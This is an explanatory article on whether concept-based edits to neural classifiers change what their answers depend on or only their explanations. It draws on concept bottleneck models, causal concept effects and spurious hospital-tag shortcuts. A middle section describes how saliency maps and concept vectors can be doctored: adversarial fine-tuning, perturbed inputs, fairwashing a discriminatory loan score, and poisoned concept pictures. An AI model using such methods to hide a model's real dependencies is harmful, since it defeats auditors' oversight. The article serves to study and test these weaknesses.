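# Whether concept-based interventions correct a model's reasoning or only its explanations

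## What is a concept-based intervention?

A concept-based intervention is a deliberate change to a neural network made through an idea that people have a word for, such as "striped" or "bone spur". A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts until the program's answers match a collection of labelled examples. Nobody writes the resulting rules, and a person can learn almost nothing about them by reading the parameters one by one. Concepts let people examine and change the network in larger units. For example, a radiologist who finds that a model has scored a smudge on an X-ray as a bone spur can change that score and get a new answer.

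Researchers who make such edits often describe them as correcting the model's reasoning. "Reasoning" here can simply mean what the model's answers depend on, without implying anything mental. Correcting it then means changing that dependence in a way that holds on new cases. A surface change alters the explanation, or some of the answers, but not what the answers depend on. The two kinds of change can look alike from the outside, so people can disagree about which one an edit has made.

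### Inside an image classifier

A network that sorts photographs might have "zebra" as one of its labels. It receives a photograph as pixel values and passes them through layers of arithmetic. Each inner layer produces a list of numbers called the photograph's representation at that layer. The last layer gives each label a score, and the network picks the label with the highest score. The network is a black-box model because nobody designed the steps in between for people to read.

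Here, a concept is a property people can name and recognise. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept more precisely as a word, such as "red", paired with the set of objects it is true of, so that each identifies the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, which allows for concepts that a network uses but no human language describes. Such concepts may well exist, but people can't ask for a change to something they have no word for, so the edits discussed here involve concepts people can name.

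Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, gave what is now the standard way to check whether a classifier's representation contains a concept such as "striped". They run photographs of striped things and random photographs through the network and record the representations at one layer. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets of representations apart. A linear probe separates the sets with a flat boundary, and the vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector for "striped". In one of their tests, thirty pictures per concept were enough. Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so they repeat the training, typically 500 times, against fresh random pictures and keep only the concepts whose results are consistent.

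A successful probe shows that "striped" can be read off the representation. Whether the zebra score makes any use of it is a separate matter, and that is what an attribution tries to measure. An attribution is a score for how much an input region, a feature or a concept contributed to a prediction. The best-known sort is the saliency map, which colours each pixel by how fast the label's score changes as that pixel changes. The same calculus works for concepts. Write f(x) for the representation of photograph x, h for the rest of the network up to the zebra score, and v for the "striped" vector, scaled to length one. The sensitivity of "zebra" to "striped" is then

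S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

If S(x) is positive, a tiny move towards "striped" raises the zebra score for photograph x. The measure for the whole class is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

These methods all look for concepts after training, whereas a concept bottleneck model has them built in. In the version that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) describe in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, the network first predicts a fixed list of named concepts from the image, then predicts the label from those concept values only. One of their models predicts 112 attributes of a bird, such as wing colour and beak shape, and uses them to identify which of 200 species it belongs to. Someone has to label the concepts in the training images, which is expensive. Accuracy fell only modestly on the bird photographs, where the best of three bottleneck versions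 got 19.9% wrong, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays graded for arthritis, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the ordinary one. The concepts were also harder to recover from the ordinary network, where linear probes got 9.3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models.

### What an edit can change

Interventions differ in where they enter the computation.

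- A concept's value for one input: the user of a bottleneck model overwrites a predicted value, say "bone spur" from yes to no, and the model recomputes the label for that image.
- A direction in the representation: *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) describes pushing a representation along a concept activation vector, or projecting the concept out so that nothing is left along that direction.
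- The weight a concept carries: Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, fit a bottleneck onto an already trained network and set a concept's weight for a label to zero, for instance the weight of "dog" for the label "table" when every table in the training photographs came with a dog.
- The network's parameters, through further training: Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening in Black Box*, present CBM-HNMU, which edits a bottleneck approximation of an image classifier and then trains the classifier to imitate the edited version.

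Real methods mix these. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, designed a procedure to let a doctor overwrite concept values in an ordinary network, which has no dedicated place to set them. The procedure trains a probe, looks for a new representation close to the old one from which the probe reads the doctor's values, and feeds that representation into the remaining layers. The user changes a value, and the method implements the change by editing the representation. Similarly, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced a family of methods for suppressing misleading cues. One variant only projects a direction out, while another, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains, also needs further training.

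Overwriting a concept's value for one image doesn't change the model's parameters. The model's answers still depend on the same things as before, and it processes the next image in the same way. This kind of edit therefore can't correct the model's reasoning in the sense above, however good the new answer is. It can still test that reasoning, because it shows how the label changes when the concept's value changes.

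A concept-based intervention also changes the model's estimate of a concept, not the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's estimate of a patient's swelling may well make its predicted arthritis grade more accurate, but inducing swelling in the patient would not affect the joint.

### Errors of perception and errors of inference

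A bottleneck model has two stages and can make errors at either. In an error of perception, the model gets a concept wrong, for example by giving "striped" a value near zero when the photograph shows stripes. Laguna and colleagues illustrate their method with a grizzly bear that a network labels "otter". Changing a few concept values, including "fierce" and "timid", changes the label to "grizzly bear".

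In an error of inference, the model draws the wrong conclusion from correct concept values. Kim and colleagues found a clear example in a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. Aneurysms are a sign of the more advanced grades, but the network's score for grade 1, the mild form, was also sensitive to them, and the network often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted wanted to tell the model to give aneurysms less importance for grade 1, and had no complaint about its ability to detect them.

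In the most discussed case, a model reading chest X-rays treats the marks of a particular hospital as a sign of disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one system (Mount Sinai) and 1.2% of those from another (the National Institutes of Health), so the hospital system alone was a strong predictor of pneumonia. Ranking patients by hospital system alone put a random ill patient above a random healthy one 86% of the time. Networks could identify the system for more than 99.9% of the images from these two. A pneumonia model trained on both scored 93.1% on the same ranking measure for new images from those systems, but 81.5% for images from the third system, in Indiana.

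Those figures show that the shortcut was available and that performance fell elsewhere, which isn't quite proof that the model took it. A further experiment comes closer. Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals, and a tenfold gap raised performance on images from those hospitals while bringing no such gain in Indiana. (The "hospital tag" is itself a simplification. Printed markers on the image were among the telling features, but many regions of an X-ray gave the hospital away.)

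Something similar happens in more recent systems. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that when a large model sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, one of its top concepts was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors. The wires are there in the images, but they show that a doctor was already worried about the patient, not what is wrong.

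Why does fixing the first kind of error not fix the second? A toy model makes it plain. Suppose a bottleneck model has two concepts, each 0 or 1, and computes

score = 2 × (cloudy lung) + 2 × (hospital tag) − 1

and answers "pneumonia" when the score is above zero. Anna has a cloudy lung and no tag on her X-ray, and the model misses the cloud. Her score is −1 and the answer is "healthy". A doctor sets "cloudy lung" to 1, the score becomes 1, and the answer is now right. Ben has clear lungs and a tag. The model gets both concepts right, computes a score of 1 and answers "pneumonia". There is no concept value here for the doctor to correct. A model that recognised every cloudy lung in the world would still get Ben wrong, because his trouble lies in the 2 in front of "hospital tag". Setting that weight to zero rescues Ben, and it does nothing for Anna if the model goes on missing her cloud.

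The doctor could get the right answer for Ben by falsely entering that he has no tag, but would have to do the same for the next tagged patient with clear lungs.

The two errors can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a model may predict the right concept value from the wrong evidence. Koh and colleagues assigned attributes in the bird data by species, so if more than half the crows had black wings, every crow was labelled as having them. A network trained on such labels could recognise a crow by its beak and infer the black wings. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) argues that something like this happens, and that the learned concepts do not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. Its evidence comes from methods that explain a network after training, which have problems of their own, so it suggests a problem but does not reliably measure it. Still, high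 concept accuracy is not enough to show that the perception stage detects the concepts in the image.

### The dispute

Xiong and colleagues make the strong claim that their method "actively corrects black-box errors by aligning human and neural network reasoning", and they cite higher accuracy and explanations that shift away from misleading features. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) makes the more modest claim that watching how a model's predictions respond to concept edits lets one assess whether its reasoning agrees with that of the experts who labelled the concepts. Used this way, edits test the model's reasoning and may show that it differs from the experts'.

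Critics reply that accuracy and explanations can both change without the model's reasoning being corrected. Accuracy can rise this way in the toy model. Suppose it reads every concept correctly for 100 patients, of whom 40 are ill and 40 healthy with a tag, and 2 are ill and 18 healthy without one. The original rule gets the 40 healthy tagged patients wrong, for an accuracy of 60%. Changing the constant from −1 to −2.5, with both weights left alone, raises accuracy to 98%. Yet the tag counts for exactly as much as before, and a cloudy lung without a tag no longer leads to a diagnosis. Barez and colleagues make the stronger, general claim that two models can give the same output for every input while one relies on sound features and the other on brittle shortcuts.

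Explanations can also fail to match the model's computation. Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer a hybrid version of their bottleneck in which a second path carries information from the representation straight to the label. If a user sets the weight of "dog" to zero, the displayed explanation of "table" will no longer mention dogs, but the researchers note that some information about dogs may remain in the second path. Kim and colleagues tested whether saliency maps show people what a network relies on. They trained networks on pictures with captions written into them and asked 50 people to judge from the maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more. People were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

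A small recent study, *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026), shows how hard the evidence can be to interpret even when researchers examine a network's internal components. Muhumuza and Kalenzi found a component of an image model that concentrates on text stamped in the corner of chest X-rays, in 123 of 200 images. Painting over the text shifted the component's attention towards the lungs. Further training of the whole network left the pattern in place in 121 of the 123. When they switched the component off in a working X-ray classifier, only 5% of the predictions changed, and predictions for the affected images changed no more often than the rest. They conclude that other components carry the same information. The result fits just as well with a classifier whose answers hardly depend on the text, in which case there was little in its reasoning to correct.

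## How would a corrected model differ from a corrected explanation?

A classifier small enough to check by hand makes the difference easy to see. Suppose it takes in two facts about an X-ray, whether it shows a lesion (L) and whether it carries a hospital tag (T), each 0 or 1. It computes

score = 2L + 3T − 2.5

and answers "disease" when the score is above zero. Patients have the disease exactly when they have the lesion. The tag is a spurious concept: it goes with the disease in the data but is no valid reason for a diagnosis. Of 1,000 patients, 475 have neither lesion nor tag, 475 have both, 25 have only the lesion and 25 have only the tag.

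The classifier is right about the 950 patients who have both a lesion and a tag, or neither, and wrong about the other 50, so its accuracy is 95%. It gives a sick patient with a lesion but no tag a score of −0.5 and labels them "healthy", and it gives a healthy patient with a tag but no lesion a score of 0.5 and labels them "disease". Worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among groups of patients sorted by true label and tag, reveals these failures because it is 0% here.

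### Four edits to one classifier

The simplest edit changes only the weights that the classifier reports. The screen could then show the lesion as the only factor, as a doctor would hope, but every patient would get the same answer as before.

Another edit adds 1 to every score, so the rule becomes 2L + 3T − 1.5. The 25 patients with only a lesion now get the right answer, and accuracy rises to 97.5%. But the tag still has a weight of 3, and a healthy patient with a tag is still diagnosed with the disease. No other constant would do better, because the tag has a larger weight than the lesion, so any constant that lets a lesion alone trigger a diagnosis also lets a tag alone trigger one.

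Deleting the tag's weight targets the fault directly, but accuracy drops to 50%. The score becomes 2L − 2.5, which is never above zero, so the classifier labels everyone healthy. The old constant, −2.5, only made sense when the tag could contribute 3 points.

Finally, someone could delete the tag's weight and reset the constant, which gives the rule 2L − 1. This rule is correct for all 1,000 patients.

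So a model can be accurate for the wrong reasons, or use the right reasons and still be inaccurate. Anyone judging by accuracy alone would keep the added 1 and reject the deletion, although the deletion removed the dependence on the tag and left only the constant wrong. Adding 1 and deleting the tag's weight together gives the rule 2L − 1.5, which is also correct for everyone.

### The causal effect of a concept

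To say what a model's answers depend on, one needs a measure. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, proposed comparing what a classifier does when a concept is there with what it does when the concept is not, everything else being equal:

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here I is an image, f(I) is the classifier's output for it, and E is the average over images. The expression do(C = 1) means putting the concept into the image, whether or not it was there before, without changing the other concepts.

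The "do" matters because without it, the formula compares images that happen to have a tag with images that don't, and those also differ in other ways. Of the patients with a tag, 95% have a lesion, against 5% of those without, so even the perfect rule, 2L − 1, predicts "disease" for 95% of the first group and 5% of the second. That is a difference of 0.9 for a concept the rule doesn't use. If someone instead adds or removes tags without changing the lesions, no prediction changes and the causal effect is 0.

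The same calculation for the other rules, with "disease" counted as 1 and "healthy" as 0, gives the last two columns below.

| Rule | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Causal effect of tag on answers | Causal effect of lesion on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2L + 3T − 2.5 (original) | 95% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Original, with different reported weights | 95% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 2L + 3T − 1.5 (1 added) | 97.5% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
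| 2L − 2.5 (tag's weight deleted) | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2L − 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |

The lesion has a weight of 2 in the original rule but never changes the rule's answer, because the score is above zero exactly when there is a tag. An attribution based on the weights would correctly show that the lesion contributes to the score, but this wouldn't imply that the lesion had ever changed a diagnosis.

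The added 1 is harder to judge. It leaves the tag's weight at 3 but halves the tag's effect on the answers, because patients with a lesion now get "disease" with or without a tag. In one sense this partly corrects the classifier, since the lesion now affects some of the answers. But the tag moves the score as much as before, and it still determines the answer for patients without a lesion. A claim about a causal effect needs to specify whether the effect is on the score or the answer, and for which cases.

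Goyal and colleagues tested their measure of causal effect on a network that sorted pictures of a single coloured bar into horizontal and vertical. They could repaint any bar, so they could compute the effect of colour exactly. In one training set, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. Given enough training data, the network still learned to ignore colour. Repainting a bar didn't change the network's answer, so the causal effect was zero. But TCAV, the class-wide sensitivity score that Kim and colleagues built from concept activation vectors, was 1.0, its maximum. In another training set, where 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical ones were red, the network did use colour, with a causal effect of 0.58, and TCAV was again 1.0.

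Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and label makes TCAV's scores misleading. Part of the gap may also exist because the scores don't reflect the size of each sensitivity, so a slightly positive sensitivity in every image is enough for a score of 1.0.

Most concepts are harder to change than the colour of a bar, so for other pictures the researchers trained a generative model to produce the altered versions. On the lopsided bars, one variant of this model estimated the effect at 0.59, close to the truth, and a second estimated it at 0.30. On a different set of bars, the second variant estimated 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39. An estimated causal effect near zero can therefore result from a poor picture generator as well as from a classifier that ignores the concept.

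Text has the same difficulty. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoid it by controlling how the text is generated. They specify how the concepts behind a document, such as a CV, influence one another, and a language model writes the document. Then they change one concept, keep the random inputs fixed, and have the language model write the document again. The difference between a classifier's outputs for the two versions is the concept's effect for that document, and the average difference over documents is its effect for the population.

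Toker and colleagues used these effects to grade explanation methods, partly by whether a method ranks concepts in the order of their true effects. Even the best methods left a lot of room for improvement. In the study, changing one concept also changes other concepts that depend on it, so the measured effect can include those further changes. To measure the effect of the hospital tag alone, one has to keep the lesion the same.

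### Changing the explanation alone

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction. A screen that shows only the lesion's weight is plausible but not faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also explain why useful explanations needn't be faithful. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. They conclude that human judgement of explanations should play no part in measuring faithfulness. A doctor who approves of an explanation, for example, has compared it with medical knowledge and has no way of comparing it with the model.

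Between 2019 and 2020 several groups showed how far attributions can move while predictions hardly change. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, gave image classifiers some further training with a loss of the form

loss = classification error + λ × penalty on the saliency map

where the penalty is low if the map looks the way the manipulator wants, and λ sets how much that counts. In one version the maps highlighted the frame of the picture whatever the picture showed. For one network and a common kind of map this worked on 97.3% of 10,000 test images, while accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.2%. Swapping the map for "elephant" with the map for "fire truck" was harder. It succeeded on about 95% of test images in one network and on almost none in another.

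Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, left the network alone and changed the picture. Their procedure searches for a picture x′ close to the original x that makes

‖h(x′) − target‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

as small as possible, where h is the saliency map, g is the network's output and γ balances the two terms. A photograph of a dog can then look the same to a person and get the same classification, yet have the saliency map of a cat photograph. They ran this on 100 images for each of six explanation methods, and no classification changed.

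This happens because the score of a typical network, plotted against its input, consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the prediction is therefore piecewise linear, while the attribution, which measures slope, is piecewise constant. A small step across a kink barely changes the score but changes the slope abruptly. Dombrowski and colleagues found that smoothing the kinks when computing the attribution map recovers the original explanation and makes new attacks harder.

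The clearest mechanism comes from Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. ("Fairwashing" means doctoring explanations so that a model looks fairer than it is.) A bank decides on loans with

score = 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and the scale of income is such that the two features are of similar size. The weights give the discrimination away. So the bank adds a third input, taxes, which for every applicant are exactly 0.4 times income. The quantity 0.4 × income − taxes is then zero for everybody, and the bank can add any multiple of it to the score without changing a single decision. Adding it 1,000 times gives

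score = 0.9 × gender + 400.1 × income − 1,000 × taxes

For an applicant with an income of 1, income now contributes 400.1, taxes contribute −400, and gender contributes 0.9 or −0.9. The two large terms add up to only 0.1, so gender still decides the outcome. But an attribution that multiplies each weight by its input makes the decision look purely financial.

The new attribution is true in a narrow sense, because the score would rise sharply if an applicant's income rose while their taxes stayed the same. But this doesn't happen with real applicants. The causal test is more reliable, because switching an applicant from woman to man adds 1.8 points under either rule. It requires altered cases that could occur, since anyone who changed income without changing taxes would also be misled.

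Anders and colleagues prove a general version of this. Real images occupy a thin slice of the space of all possible inputs. Training determines what a network does within the slice, but not how its score would change in directions that lead out of it, and common attribution methods mostly pick up those directions. They trained image classifiers whose saliency maps showed the number 42, with a change in accuracy of about 0.2 percent. They also proposed discarding the part of an attribution that points out of the slice. With this correction, the original and doctored models in the loan example get the same explanation. Applying it to images requires first estimating where the slice lies, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for one set of small pictures.

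Concept-based explanations are vulnerable to tampering with the example pictures used to compute each concept activation vector. Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, altered only those pictures. They took 40 striped pictures and 1,000 unrelated ones, and averaged the representations of the unrelated pictures. Then they changed each striped picture slightly, by at most 8/255 of the brightness range at any pixel, to bring its representation as close as possible to that average. The probe can no longer detect stripes in the altered pictures' representations, so its vector points in a different direction.

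The network and the zebra photographs stayed the same throughout, but the average sensitivity of "zebra" to "striped" fell from between 0.66 and 0.90 in four layers to between 0.17 and 0.44 across different versions of the attack. Brown and Kvinge also made "corgi" look important for recognising honeycombs by moving pictures of corgis towards honeycomb textures. Even without an attack, adding random noise to the striped pictures lowered the sensitivity in one layer from 0.90 to 0.62.

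Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) later showed in *Concept activation vectors* that the non-concept pictures are also a weak point. In one simple method, the vector is the average representation of the concept pictures minus the average representation of the non-concept pictures. The choice of non-concept pictures, which researchers usually treat as arbitrary, therefore determines half of this calculation. Schnoor and colleagues used this to raise or lower sensitivity scores, though they manipulated the representations directly, as a worst case.

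Defences have improved since. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) replicates a fairwashing attack, in which models use a protected attribute such as race while their explanations point to harmless features. Its metric scored the correct explanation above the false ones every time. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) proposes stress-testing whether a network's concepts and answers stay in the right relation, rather than only the answers. Still, *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that, in general, nobody can rule out fairwashing completely.

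Most people who edit models aren't trying to deceive anyone, but attacks still matter to them because their methods overlap with the attackers'. A well-meaning developer who trains a network until its saliency maps look right is minimising the same kind of loss as Heo and colleagues, and may get the same kind of result.

### Five tests of a correction

Each of these failures suggests something to check before calling an edit a correction.

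1. The answer follows the concept when someone changes only that concept in the input. After a real correction, adding or removing a tag leaves the diagnosis alone, while adding or removing a lesion changes it. Both halves are necessary. Deleting the tag's weight passes the half about the tag, but the resulting classifier ignores the lesion as well.

2. The repair holds on new cases where the old correlation does not. Ordinary test data won't do, because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* points out, they often contain the same spurious correlation as the training data. Suppose another hospital sends 250 patients of each of the four kinds. The original rule drops from 95% to 50%, and 2L − 1 stays at 100%. The rule with the added 1 gets 75%, which looks like a large improvement until one notices that its worst-group accuracy is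 still 0%. Unfortunately the telling cases are rare. A random sample of 40 from the original 1,000 patients would contain, on average, a single patient with only a tag. The same study found that such scarcity makes it unreliable to choose between repaired models on validation data.

3. Existing competence survives. Deleting the tag's weight rescues the 25 healthy patients with a tag and loses the 475 patients who have both lesion and tag. Something similar happened in a language model that Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, edited to mend a logical error: accuracy on rules it had already mastered fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the edit was a label override, pushing the model towards one answer whatever the input.

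4. A control edit does worse. Say a developer raises the lesion's weight from 2 to 3 and reports that accuracy has gone up to 97.5%. Adding 1 to every score involves no concept at all, and it gives every patient the same answer as the developer's edit. The gain is real, but it is no evidence that attention to the lesion produced it. Measurements need controls as well. Goyal and colleagues estimated the effect of a dummy concept assigned to images at random and got 0.003, about as close to zero as one could ask.

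5. An independent measure agrees, meaning one that played no part in making the edit. If a method trains a network to be less sensitive along a particular vector, lower sensitivity along that vector shows only that the training worked. Heo and colleagues ran a check of the right kind on one of their doctored networks. They disrupted the pixels of each picture in the order of importance given by a saliency map and recorded how quickly the prediction weakened. With the original network's map, the doctored network weakened almost exactly as the original did. With the doctored network's own map, the prediction weakened more slowly than with pixels in random order. So the network was still using the same parts of the picture, and the new map was wrong. (Disrupted pictures are unlike the ones a network trains on, but here both networks faced the same disruption.)

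In related work on language models, *Walk the Talk?* (2025) changes concepts in a question, estimates their effects on the model's answers, and compares those effects with how often the model's explanations cite each concept.

The results will usually be a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that perfectly faithful explanations probably don't exist, and that asking how faithful an explanation is for a given task or kind of input is more useful. Even the degree of faithfulness is hard to establish. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still measure it with proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

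### Is there any reasoning beyond the answers?

A sceptic could say that this distinction is confused, because a classifier is a function from inputs to answers, and two classifiers that give the same answers cannot differ in any other way. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the research on faithfulness relies on a form of this idea, the assumption that models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They state the assumption without defending it.

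Whether comparing answers is a good test depends on which inputs are included. The rules "disease if there is a lesion" and "disease if there is a tag" are different, but they give the same answer for all 950 patients whose lesion and tag go together. Agreement on the available data is therefore not enough to show that two rules are the same.

The objection is much stronger if the sceptic means every possible input. The toy classifier has only four possible inputs, so trying them all shows whether its answers depend on the tag, with no need to look at the weights. The sceptic seems right that if correcting a model's reasoning means changing what its answers depend on, a correction must change its answer to at least one input.

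In practice nobody can test every input, a point Barbiero and colleagues make about checking whether a model and a person always reach the same result. A picture of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. Looking at the model's internal steps is one way to learn how it would handle untested cases. Someone who sees the terms 2L + 3T − 2.5 can predict the model's output for a healthy patient with a tag before any such patient turns up.

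Knowing a model's internal steps also helps to predict what an edit will do, and its answers alone may not be enough for this even in principle. For example, the rule 3T − 2.5 has no term for the lesion, but both it and the original rule answer "disease" exactly when there is a tag. They agree on all four possible inputs, so no test of their answers could tell them apart. If an edit then deletes the tag's weight in each and sets the constant to −1, the original becomes 2L − 1, which classifies everyone correctly, while the other becomes −1, which classifies everyone as healthy. A person who wants to repair the model, not just audit it, therefore needs to know which rule it uses.

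But the internal steps can be misleading too. Someone who saw the lesion's weight of 2 in the original rule might reasonably think that lesions influence its diagnoses. However, changing the lesion in any of the 1,000 patients would leave that patient's diagnosis the same.

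## Does correcting a concept correct the prediction?

Networks trained on real images often respond better to corrections than that toy classifier, and published tests show gains of 5 to more than 20 percentage points. But most of these tests take the corrections from the dataset's labels, and the results are much weaker when people make the corrections.

### Overwriting a concept's value

A bottleneck model predicts concept values, and a function g computes the label from them. In 2020, Koh and colleagues proposed the basic test of giving the model the true value of a concept and checking whether the label becomes more accurate. They envisioned a radiologist supplying the true value, but their experiments used an "oracle", a program that looks it up in the dataset.

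On knee X-rays, which the model grades from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the root-mean-square error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues took this as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but said showing this would require careful studies with people.

Correction didn't help every model. One version, trained with very little weight on getting the concepts right, became slightly less accurate when it received true values. Its concept values no longer matched the concepts they were named after, and g had learned to use those mismatched values. A g trained on true concept values was the most accurate version when someone corrected all ten concepts, but slightly less accurate than other versions when nobody corrected any, because it then received imperfect predictions, which it hadn't seen in training. Corrections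 also had less effect when g was a simple linear function, although the models had been about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

On bird photographs, accuracy rose substantially, but only after corrections to several groups of attributes, with all the wing colours, for example, corrected together as one group. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a baseline model needed about 13 corrections per photograph to go from 68% to 90% accuracy. They attribute this to each correction leaving the other values unchanged. A person who learns that a bird has white wings will think a white belly more likely, but the model's value for the belly stays the same.

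Their remedy is a second, small network that takes the corrected list and adjusts the values the user has not entered. In some tests this cut the number of corrections by more than 70%. However, the network learns from the training data which concepts occur together, so it would presumably learn spurious pairings as readily as real ones. In the toy data, where 95% of tagged patients have a lesion, it would raise the value for the lesion when a doctor confirmed the tag.

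Another weakness of the bird results is that the dataset assigns attributes by species, so entering enough true values identifies the species regardless of what the model found in the picture. Koh and colleagues corrected only the attributes of visible parts but still called the results optimistic.

### The same test for a black-box model

Laguna and colleagues correct a concept in an ordinary network by editing the representation. If z is the representation of an image at one layer and g is the rest of the network, the label is g(z). Their method has three steps.

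1. Train a probe q to predict the concept values from z, using a small set of images with concept labels.

2. Take the concept values c′ that the user wants, and find the representation z′ that minimises

   λ · L_c(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

Here L_c measures how far the probe's reading of z′ is from c′, and d is the distance between the old and new representations. λ sets the weight of L_c relative to d.

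3. Pass z′ to the rest of the network and show the user the new label, g(z′).

The distance term keeps the edit small. Without it, z′ could be any representation with the right probe reading, including one unrelated to the image.

Laguna and colleagues then define a model's intervenability as

E[L_y(g(z), y) − L_y(g(z′), y)]

where y is the true label, L_y is the error of the prediction, and E averages over images and over choices of which concepts to correct. It is simply the average amount by which corrections reduce the error. A value near zero means that they make no difference, and a negative value means that they do harm.

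The measure can also serve as a training target. Laguna and colleagues fine-tune the network to minimize E[L_y(g(z′), y)], so that g learns to produce the right label from corrected representations. In the version they tested, they train only g and leave the probe and the layers that produce z unchanged.

They tried this on three main kinds of data:

- Synthetic data: when the concepts contained everything relevant to the label, corrections improved an untuned network, but much less than they improved a bottleneck model. Fine-tuning closed most of the gap. When some relevant concepts were missing, the black-box networks did better than the bottleneck model.
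- Animal photographs with 85 attributes: corrections helped even without fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned networks did better than the bottleneck models. As with the birds, all animals of a species share the same attributes.
- Chest X-rays: the label was whether the X-ray showed any finding, and the concepts were 13 more specific entries from radiologists' reports. Corrections hardly improved the untuned networks. After fine-tuning they clearly did, and by more than they improved the bottleneck model.

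The X-ray result is the most informative because fine-tuning changed neither the representation nor the probe. The same correction to the same X-ray therefore produced the same z′ before and after fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned g made much better use of it than the original g did. The concepts could be read from the original network's representation and changed there, but its predictions hardly depended on the part that the edit changed. Laguna and colleagues suggest that these predictions may not have relied strongly on the concepts.

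A correction can also fail when the network does use the concept, because the probe may read a different copy of it. Suppose a network represents a lung with two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and sets both to 1 when it detects cloudiness and to 0 otherwise. The probe reads z₁, while the network computes the score 2z₂ − 1 and answers "pneumonia" when the score is above zero. If the network misses a cloud, both numbers are 0. When a doctor corrects the concept to "cloudy", the nearest representation that satisfies the probe is (1, 0), so the score stays at −1 and the answer doesn't change.

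Fine-tuning could change the rule to 2z₁ − 1, and the doctor's correction would then work. But it would also work if z₂ had stood for the hospital tag, so the correction would give the same result whether the original network had sound reasoning or a shortcut. Success after fine-tuning therefore shows that the new network uses the concepts, but not what the original network used.

The new network's response to corrections of the cloud also doesn't show that it has stopped using anything else. A score of 2z₁ + 2 × (hospital tag) − 1 would respond to those corrections too, while still depending on the tag. Finding out whether the tag still matters requires changing the tag.

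The fine-tuned network also makes different predictions when nobody corrects anything. On the X-rays, the chance that it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one was 80.8%, up from 78.9% for the original. This modest improvement may be a good reason to use the new network, but a doctor who corrects it is no longer learning about the original.

Making the concepts easier to read doesn't seem to be enough. Laguna and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to predict the concepts alongside the label. On synthetic data, this raised the probe's score on the same ranking measure from 71.6% to 78.4%. But when relevant concepts were missing, corrections improved these networks less than they improved the untuned ones.

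### Corrections that give away the answer

In the X-ray experiment, a patient with a fracture has a finding by definition, so the true concept values nearly determine the label. A network fine-tuned on them might learn little more than to infer the label from those values.

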